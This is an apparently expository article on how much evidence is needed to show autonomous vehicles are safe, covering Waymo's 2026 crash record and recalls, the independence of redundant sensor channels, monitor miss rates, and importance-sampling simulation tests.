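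At its pace in early 2026, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July, the distance required for the zero-failure test. It would reach 435 million in the spring of 2027, enough if there has been one death, and 711 million in late 2028, enough if there have been three. Waymo didn't set a distance and a permitted number of deaths in advance, so this calculation is a rough guide and not a formal test.

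The human rate is also an imperfect match. It covers all American roads, including freeways and rural highways, while the hub's comparison covers city streets. It also divides each death among the miles of every vehicle in the crash, while this calculation counts the whole death against Waymo, even if another driver was at fault.

Waymo's death rate is probably lower than that of human drivers, because its rate of serious crashes is lower and many of the same hazards cause both serious crashes and deaths. But this inference is based on three crashes, and it wouldn't hold if the fleet's rare failures tended to happen at high speed.

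### Whether the miles can be added together

The Poisson calculation treats all 271.3 million miles as a single test of one car, but Waymo has changed the software, the hardware and the places where it drives. Its total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so it drove more than a third of the miles in the following six months.

Waymo defends pooling data by arguing that smaller subsets give less certain results. It adds that researchers commonly group different manufacturers' products when studying a technology such as automatic emergency braking.

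Suppose instead that each software version were judged only on its own record and drove for one month, or about 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo about 11, so a month is enough to show a large difference. If an update doubled Waymo's rate to 22 a month, the company would probably notice the increase in the monthly figures, although the all-time rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles.

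Deaths are too rare for this method. A version as deadly as human drivers would have an 84% chance of finishing the month without killing anyone, and one ten times as deadly would still have a 17% chance.

The record gives some support for pooling. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and after 271.3 million miles the reduction is 82%. The average has not become noticeably worse as the fleet has grown and received many updates. Waymo's rate also varies less between cities than the human rate does, ranging from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

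But these are all warm American cities with little snow. In 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, planning for London, Munich and Singapore, and testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The hub also leaves freeways out of its comparison because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Crash rates on dry city streets may therefore be a poor guide to crash rates on icy freeways.

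Waymo's main reply is that it doesn't rely on miles driven with older software to approve new versions. It evaluates every candidate version against set criteria before release, and developers can include replays of difficult situations from past driving in these tests. On this view, a good crash record is evidence that the approval process works, and the same process should work in new cities. The reply is reasonable where new conditions resemble old ones. Replays can reveal whether an update has broken something that used to work, but not how it would handle a situation the fleet has never met.

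### Situations that keep arriving

How much this gap matters depends on how many unfamiliar situations remain. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, has long argued that these situations may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of the risk comes from a very large number of situations that are each very rare. If so, fixing them one by one would do little to reduce the risk.

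Suppose situation $i$ occurs $\lambda_i$ times per mile, and the developer fixes it perfectly the first time it appears. After $n$ miles, the expected rate of new surprises is

$$R(n) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

The table compares three invented worlds. In each of them, a new car meets one surprise per million miles.

| Number of situations | How often each occurs | New ones found in 100 million miles | Surprise rate left after 100 million miles | After 1 billion miles |
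|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10 million miles | 10 | 0.005% | Almost none |
| 1,000 | Once in 1 billion miles | 95 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | Once in 100 billion miles | 100 | 99.9% | 99% |

In the first world, testing and fixing nearly eliminate surprises. In the last, 100 fixes barely change the car's chance of encountering one. After 100 million miles, a developer could hardly tell the second world from the third, because the number of discoveries is nearly the same in both.

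The model is too pessimistic if one fix covers many related situations. A network that learns to avoid one kind of overturned vehicle may also avoid other kinds. A car can also respond safely to something it doesn't recognise, such as by slowing down and keeping clear. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that most surprises so far have been harmless or manageable, but it doesn't show that they have become less frequent.

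Koopman thinks Waymo's safety claims are overstated and wouldn't apply to other companies even if they were true. He expects that it will be years before anyone knows the net effect at scale. Zipper (2026) also considers the question open in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The figures support that caution for deaths and for driving in new conditions, but the evidence of an improvement in injury crashes on the streets where Waymo already operates is now too strong to call the question open there.

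### Closed freeway lanes and school buses

Waymo's recalls show how its approval process performs when conditions change. The company began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles. Construction and police activity both later caused problems, and Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director had noted at the time of the launch that they can be different on freeways.

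By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Waymo paused freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to Motor1, the planned fix was software that would detect construction zones and keep the cars out of them. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

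The problem came back in the autumn, when AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere and, on 19 November, filed the recall of all 4,488 vehicles. Stopping freeway service is only an interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on the software fix in late November.

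Closed lanes are not especially rare, and Waymo knew about them in advance. But the arrangement of cones, signs, trucks and patrol cars varies, so a fix for the spring's closures may not have covered the autumn's. This resembles the heavy-tail problem, although the variation here is within a single familiar category.

Rarity explains the school-bus recall less well, because school buses use the streets where Waymo had most of its experience. In November 2025, NHTSA released a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 times a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district that an update had fixed the problem.

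Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had failed, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn freeway incidents. Passing a school bus doesn't enter the crash statistics either unless the car hits someone. A fleet can therefore repeat a dangerous mistake many times while its crash rate stays low. Waymo describes recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it moves into more complex environments. A company can update or restrict every car in its fleet within days, which no one can do with human drivers, but the repeated incidents show that a completed update is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

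Two other recalls involved failures after the car had detected the hazard. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo obeyed a police officer's hand signal to stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The software didn't retain the instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

The other recall, in May, covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for floodwater on faster roads. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) describes how a creek swept away an empty car in San Antonio on 20 April. Waymo first responded by restricting where its cars could drive in bad weather. A monitor that only checked whether perception was working might not have raised an alarm in either case.

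### What the public data leave out

Waymo is unusual in publishing its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by pooling the driverless crashes of every company that files reports and comparing the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. Its results agree with Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix can't show how often the cars crash. The rate of closed-lane incidents is also unknown, because the hub doesn't give Waymo's freeway mileage.

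The definition of a crash has also changed. Until June 2025, it included a driverless car scraping its underside on a parking-lot entrance. An amendment then brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so totals from before and after it aren't directly comparable. The same amendment removed postcodes from the reporting form, and NHTSA restored them in September. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes. Human drivers rarely report such minor contacts, so nobody can reliably compare their rate of these with Waymo's.

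Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, including the written account of what happened. Without that account, outsiders may know that a car hit a cyclist but not whether its system had detected the cyclist before the crash.

The largest gap is in data on the learned components. The federal crash reports and Waymo's hub don't include the number of pedestrians the network missed without consequence, the number of alarms its monitors raised, or the share of those alarms that were correct. People outside Waymo therefore can't calculate the permitted error rate per frame or the chance that an error leads to a death. They also can't tell how many of the 183 injury crashes began with a perception error, or how many other injury crashes a monitor prevented.

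## Whether redundancy and monitoring reduce the data needed

Many autonomous vehicles can detect obstacles in more than one way, and developers hope this makes the cars easier to validate as well as safer. If two perception systems must fail at the same moment to cause a crash, each system can be far less reliable than the car as a whole, and a moderate failure rate takes much less driving to demonstrate than a tiny one.

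### Multiplying failure rates

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the fullest version of this argument. It targets a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour that the car causes an accident through a sensing mistake or a similar failure. By the zero-failure formula, showing this directly at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 3,400 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock.

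Suppose the car has two channels, each a complete path from a sensor to a decision about whether the situation is dangerous, and a crash requires both to miss the danger. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Each channel then needs a failure probability no higher than √10⁻⁹, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, per hour. Showing this takes about 95,000 hours per channel, which 100 cars can drive in 40 days.

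A car that brakes whenever either channel reports a danger would also brake for every phantom obstacle in either one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use three channels and a majority vote, so that one channel alone can neither hide a danger nor invent one. They don't require strict independence either. They assume that for any two channels A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) \le c\,P(A \text{ fails})\,P(B \text{ fails})$$

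where $c$ is 1 if the failures are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. If each channel misses a danger with probability at most $p$ and reports a phantom with probability at most $p$, the vote is wrong with probability at most $6cp^2$, because there are three pairs of channels and two kinds of error. With $c$ = 1, meeting the target takes about 230,000 hours of testing per channel. With $c$ = 100, it takes 2.3 million. The testing grows only with the square root of $c$, so a moderate correlation looks affordable.

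Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes the same case for Intel, with one channel using cameras and another using radar and lidar. If each goes 10⁴ hours between dangerous failures, multiplying the two gives 10⁸ hours. Weast calls a direct test of 10 million hours infeasible because it would take 30 billion miles, but at the 30 mph he assumes, it would take 300 million, a distance Waymo's driverless cars have nearly covered.

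*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), by BMW engineers and their partners, gives a smaller example. The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver having to watch the road. In the example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. A Bayesian estimate puts their miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the car would fail to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters as testing the sensors individually.

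The saving depends on which encounters each sensor missed. If the second sensor's only miss occurred in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's two misses, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters. In that case, the same Bayesian method gives a failure probability of 2/1002, about 180 times the estimate that assumes independence, even though each sensor's own record is the same. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this introductory example, and their full framework analyzes dependence separately.

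### Why testing can't establish independence

If two channels each fail at a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, they meet a joint target of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if channel B fails on no more than about one in 32,000 of the occasions when channel A fails. Showing this by counting failures takes about 95,000 failures of channel A, with channel B working every time. Channel A fails about once in 32,000 hours, so collecting that many failures takes 3 × 10⁹ hours, as long as testing the joint target directly. The same is true of any target and any pair of channels. Independence therefore reduces the driving needed only if the evidence for it comes from a source other than the driving record.

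Allowing for some correlation doesn't avoid this problem, because a limit on $c$ is a limit on how often both channels fail together, which is the rate the developer was trying to avoid measuring.

Butler and Finelli, the NASA engineers who calculated the testing time for aircraft software, had already made this objection to voting between several versions of a program. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), they consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² an hour.

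A long test can also make dependent versions look independent. In another of their examples, each version fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year of testing would probably produce no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence in fairly unreliable software but can't confirm it at the rates that matter for aircraft.

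It is reasonable to assume that redundant units fail independently when the faults are physical, because engineers can give each unit its own case and power supply. The assumption is harder to justify for design faults, which come from human reasoning, because two people working separately can make the same mistake.

### Why hard inputs defeat both channels

Channels also fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that a failure in one channel is evidence that the current input is hard, which makes a failure in the other more likely. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the chances that the channels fail on input $x$, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their averages over all inputs. If the channels fail independently on any given input, then

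$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when both channels find the same inputs hard.

Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to see, such as someone in a dark coat at dusk. Each of two channels misses 10% of these pedestrians and one in a million of the others, or about one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. If the channels fail independently on any given pedestrian, both miss 1% of the hard-to-see pedestrians, which is about one in 100,000 of all pedestrians. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives one in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of 1,000 because both channels tend to miss the same pedestrians.

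This is a common-cause failure, in which the same condition causes both channels to fail. The covariance can also be negative if each channel tends to work in the conditions where the other tends to fail. The two channels then fail together less often than independence would predict.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of the independence assumption used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small missile-defence program, which had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California wrote their programs without discussing them with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

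The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had passed several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. On average, the programs failed on seven inputs in 10,000.

If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Random variation can't explain a tenfold excess.

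The dependence varied greatly from pair to pair. One Californian program failed on 97 inputs, and one Virginian program also failed on 94 of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Another Californian program failed on 260 inputs, but no Virginian program failed on any of them. An average over many pairs would therefore be a poor estimate of the dependence between the two channels in a particular car.

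About half of all the faults affected two or more programs. Some of these shared faults came from misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The program by the student with the most experience of real-time software shared several faults with others.

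Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. The experiment rules out multiplying the failure rates without other evidence, but it doesn't show that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and Rushby point out that later work by Knight and Leveson found considerable average benefits, and that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have a long record apparently free of critical failures in the diverse parts.

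### Camera and lidar errors

Two perception networks can have more in common than two students' programs. If both are trained on the same data, and the people who labelled it never marked anyone lying on the road, both may learn to treat such a person as background. But a camera and a lidar receive different signals, so their errors may be less alike.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera-only network and a lidar-only network miss the same object. They ran both networks on the same recorded drives and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The first, second and last columns of percentages below follow from their results, and the third is the product of the two miss rates.

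| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 metres | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Both networks detect distant objects less reliably, which accounts for some of the overall correlation. But within every distance band, they also miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. Certain objects are especially hard for both. Distant pedestrians with few lidar points were missed by both networks 82% of the time.

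The second sensor is still useful. Within 10 metres, the lidar network alone misses 15.6% of objects, while the two networks together miss only 5.2%. This is a threefold reduction in misses, but it would have been more than fivefold if the two networks' misses were independent.

The corresponding value of $c$ within 10 metres is 1.8, compared with 100 in the earlier calculation, but $c$ can't be large when failures are this common. The share of the camera's misses that the lidar also misses is a better guide, and for nearby objects it is 28%. If that share also applied to rare, dangerous failures, adding the lidar would cut the camera's failure rate by a factor of about four, whereas the hopeful argument depends on a factor of 32,000.

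Nobody knows whether the share applies to dangerous failures. Cao and colleagues count every labelled object in single frames, including objects that are mostly hidden or irrelevant to the car's path, whereas a dangerous failure usually lasts for many frames and involves something the car is about to hit. The miss rates would also change with other networks or a looser rule for what counts as a detection.

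### The reply from physics

Developers reply that a good design combines sensors with different weaknesses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of radar, which works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, and cameras, which have trouble with bad weather but not with metal. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect different errors. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may report a phantom object because its light reflects off particles in the air. Since they count misses and phantoms separately, they think the two sensors' errors are still likely to be approximately independent. They add that the car would drive slowly when fog affects its lidar, which would make an emergency stop less dangerous.

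The argument is fairly convincing for radar and cameras, though the comparison by Cao and colleagues doesn't test that pairing because it included no radar. The argument is weaker for cameras and lidar because fog also makes distant lidar points fade, so the lidar can miss the same pedestrian as the camera.

Using sensors that work on different physical principles does not protect against faults that arise outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of software that freezes or delays frames before the car combines its sensor data. Calibration faults are another example. Two channels may also share a clock, a power supply or a map, and a mistaken rule about pedestrians could affect both if the same team wrote their software.

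Engineers can search for such causes and remove them, for example by giving each channel its own power supply. This makes the car safer and is a good reason to expect a lower correlation. It doesn't justify a figure as small as one in 32,000, because the search covers only the causes someone thought of.

### Testing the monitor

A monitor is also a second channel, although it outputs an alarm instead of a list of objects. If perception fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and the monitor misses a share $m$ of the failures, unnoticed failures occur at a rate of $\lambda m$ per hour. With $\lambda$ = 10⁻⁴, that is 10⁻⁶ per hour if $m$ is 1% and 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour if $m$ is 30%.

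Published miss rates are closer to 30% than to 1%. SelfOracle missed 23% of the failures at its looser setting, and the lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested reached a low miss rate only by flagging most of the harmless frames.

Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of perception failures takes about 300 real failures, all of them caught. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 3 million hours of driving. Directly testing the combined rate of 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour would take just as long, so the monitor hasn't reduced the data needed. If the monitor misses one failure during the test, the test needs about 474 failures and 4.7 million hours.

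A large fleet could drive 3 million hours, or 75 million miles at 25 mph. Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. But the company would have to leave the perception software and the monitor unchanged during the test. It would also have to find every failure that the monitor missed, and these are the hardest to find because no alarm marks them in the log.

A developer can collect 300 failures much faster by staging them or adding faults to recordings, but the result then applies only to that mix of failures. Suppose a monitor catches every perception failure in clear weather but misses 90% of those in glare. If glare causes a tenth of the failures on the road, the real miss rate is 9%. The monitor would still catch all 300 failures in a clear-weather test, and the developer would claim an unnoticed failure rate nine times too low. Tesla's degradation detector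 may have a similar weakness in poor visibility.

Developers also have to measure the miss rate again after retraining the perception network. If retraining removes only failures that the monitor used to catch, the miss rate rises and the rate of unnoticed failures stays the same.

Even a caught failure can end in a crash if the fallback doesn't work. If the fallback fails with probability $q$, the rate of failures that the car doesn't handle is

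$$\lambda\,[\,m + (1-m)\,q\,]$$

With a miss rate of 1% and a fallback that fails 5% of the time, the rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fallback, so improving the monitor further would help little.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe it has no dangerous design faults.

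A channel is perfect in this sense if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

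$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The multiplication is valid because B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design. A hard demand can expose a fault in B but can't create one, so once both probabilities are known, whether A fails on a given demand doesn't depend on whether B is perfect.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Testing A to one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, compared with 300,000 to test the whole system to one in 100,000. Testing A alone needs fewer demands because of the 99% confidence in B, which must be supported by other evidence, such as a formal proof that the design meets its specification.

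An assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and doubts about the two can be linked, since a mistake in the list of hazards could undermine confidence in both channels. Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure of the figures above but sees a 10% chance that both are ten times worse. Multiplying the averages gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the correct average of the product is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Rushby derive a cautious bound that allows for such linked doubts and needs only three estimates. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

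Perfection is especially attractive for products that sell in large numbers. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) considers a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years. If the system failed on average once in a billion trips, the chance of completing all 3 billion trips without a failure would be 5%. But if the software has a 90% chance of being perfect, the chance of no failure is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make.

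The 90% is hard to support. Bertolino and Strigini suggest looking at how many similar programs had no faults, but they note that nobody was collecting suitable statistics. Supporting 99% by this method alone would take about 300 comparable programs, none with a dangerous fault. They also recommend realistic testing even for a program that is probably perfect, because if it does have a fault, the fault may be very serious. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test could have revealed it.

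### Which checks in a car are simple enough

Bertolino and Strigini consider a claim of perfection plausible for a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and gives a yes-or-no answer, if it has few lines and branches and engineers have checked it thoroughly. Some checks in a car fit that description, but the claim covers only the question the check answers.

| Check | Is a claim of perfection plausible? | What the claim leaves out |
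|---|---|---|
| The latest lidar message is recent and its checksum matches | Yes | Whether the lidar has a clear view |
| The steering command is within a fixed limit | Yes | Whether the car should be turning |
| The car can stop within the reported gap | Yes, for the calculation | Whether the gap and the assumed road grip are correct |
| Lidar points show an obstacle in the lane | Doubtful | Dark or low objects, spray and hills |
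| An autoencoder's score is below its threshold | Only for the comparison | Whether the score reflects danger |
| The network has found every pedestrian | No | — |

Werling and colleagues describe a steering limit for a lane-keeping assistance system. The limit needs no complex perception, and it works because a driver can correct the small errors that remain. A driverless car can't rely on that correction.

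The learned monitors for unfamiliar inputs don't qualify. A monitor that has missed one dangerous failure in testing is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than $p_A$. Its miss rate may still be low enough to be useful, but the developer then has to do all the driving needed to measure it.

A channel with simple code may still be unreliable if it depends on complicated sensor processing. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which the software used a poor method for removing spikes from measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow. This part of the system had no diverse backup. A stopping-distance check in a car has the same weakness if it relies on the perception network's list of objects.

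A car also has no safe state like the reactor's, since needless hard braking can cause a crash. A simple braking channel would therefore need a second claim of perfection, that it never brakes dangerously when the road is clear. This claim is hard to believe if the channel might react to steam or spray.

A checker that relies on the car's main perception reduces only the risk from planning errors. Suppose a car makes a dangerous decision once in 10,000 hours, and 80% of these decisions begin with a perception error. A checker with a 10% chance of being imperfect lowers the bound on planning errors from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Perception errors remain at 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the total falls only from 10⁻⁴ to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. Even a checker certain to be perfect would lower the total only to 8 × 10⁻⁵.

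## Evidence from simulation and rare-event testing

Road testing is slow because dangerous situations are rare, so developers can try to make them common in simulation. A test car may drive for months before a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans at dusk, but a simulator can include that event in every run. It is hard, however, to convert failures in such a demanding test into a failure rate for ordinary roads.

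Many developers test their cars on lists of difficult scenes, a practice called scenario-based testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a developer can cover every scene on the list and still not know how often the car will crash. To calculate a failure rate, the developer also has to know how often each scene occurs in real driving. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer either. The paper cites a study of IBM software in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing many such faults may reduce the risk less than fixing a few that each cause a failure every five years.

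### Importance sampling

The simplest simulation draws each scene as often as it occurs on real roads. This is cheaper than driving but needs just as many encounters. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that the number of runs needed grows without limit as the crash probability approaches zero. If $\gamma$ is the crash probability per run, $\beta$ is the permitted error as a share of $\gamma$, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the number is about

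$$n = \frac{z^2}{\beta^2\gamma}$$

For a car that crashes once in 100,000 encounters, estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 9.6 million runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester runs hard scenes more often than they occur in reality, then gives each crash a weight that corrects for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ on real roads and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The weight is $p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimated crash probability is the average of the weights of the runs that crashed, counting every other run as zero:

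$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives a short proof that the estimate is correct on average. Sampling from $q$ produces scene $x$ $q(x)/p(x)$ times as often as sampling from $p$ would, and the weight cancels that factor.

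Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 involves someone stepping out at dusk. The tester makes half of 20,000 simulated encounters dusk scenes.

| Scene | Share on real roads | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out at dusk | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10,000 | 100 |

The weighted total is 100 × 0.002, or 0.2. Dividing by 20,000 runs gives one crash in 100,000 encounters. With 100 crashes, the margin of error is about 20%. This is the same precision as the 9.6 million plain runs, with about one five-hundredth as many runs.

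The estimate is accurate only if the weights are correct. If pedestrians actually step out at dusk in three encounters out of 1,000, the correct weight is 0.006 and the true crash rate is three times the estimate. More runs can't reveal this error. With 2 million runs, the margin of error would shrink to about 2%, but the estimate would still be about a third of the true rate.

Scene frequencies are easier to measure than crash rates. Observing 96 dusk scenes, enough to estimate their frequency to within 20%, takes about 96,000 real encounters, while observing 96 crashes takes 9.6 million. This advantage shrinks when testers define scenes by many details, because each combination is rare. Testers can't avoid counting combinations by multiplying the separate frequencies of dusk, dark coats and parked vans, because these details aren't independent. People wear dark coats most in winter, when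 dusk coincides with the evening rush.

A poor choice of test scenes can also make the result erratic. Suppose the car also crashes in one clear-view encounter in a million. There is then a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 clear-view runs contains a crash, in which case the estimate is about 9% too low. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single crash with a weight of 1.998 counts as much as 999 dusk crashes, and the estimate is about ten times too high. The method is still right on average, but a tester who runs it once could be badly misled.

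### Teaching the traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic has far more variables than a case with two kinds of scene. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to decide when the surrounding cars should behave dangerously. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

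Most of the time, the simulated cars follow a model of human driving that the researchers built from large recordings of real drivers. Every tenth of a second, the network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Each manoeuvre has a ratio, which is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test, and the weight of a run is the product of these ratios. If a cut-in has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary traffic and 1 in 10 in the test, it multiplies the weight by 0.001.

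The network is rewarded for reducing the variation in the final estimate, not for the number of crashes it causes, because even a thousand crashes that would almost never happen on a real road contribute little to the crash rate.

In a related task, the network had to cause as many crashes as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost nothing that happens in normal traffic affects whether there is a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the time steps in which the surrounding cars' actions hardly mattered, 99.3% of the total, and joined the rest together. With this "dense" version of reinforcement learning, the network learned the task.

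The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
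| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent, but it sped up testing only by a factor of 2,100 because the crashes had very unequal weights and a few of them dominated the estimate. The researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and got the same crash rate within the precision of the experiment, which is strong evidence that the weighting worked.

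The much larger speed-ups on the test tracks are less informative. The test car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, drove on a real road among simulated vehicles. Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps with the full traffic model, so they used a simplified one. The figures of 156 and 117 tests therefore apply to simpler traffic than in the other simulations.

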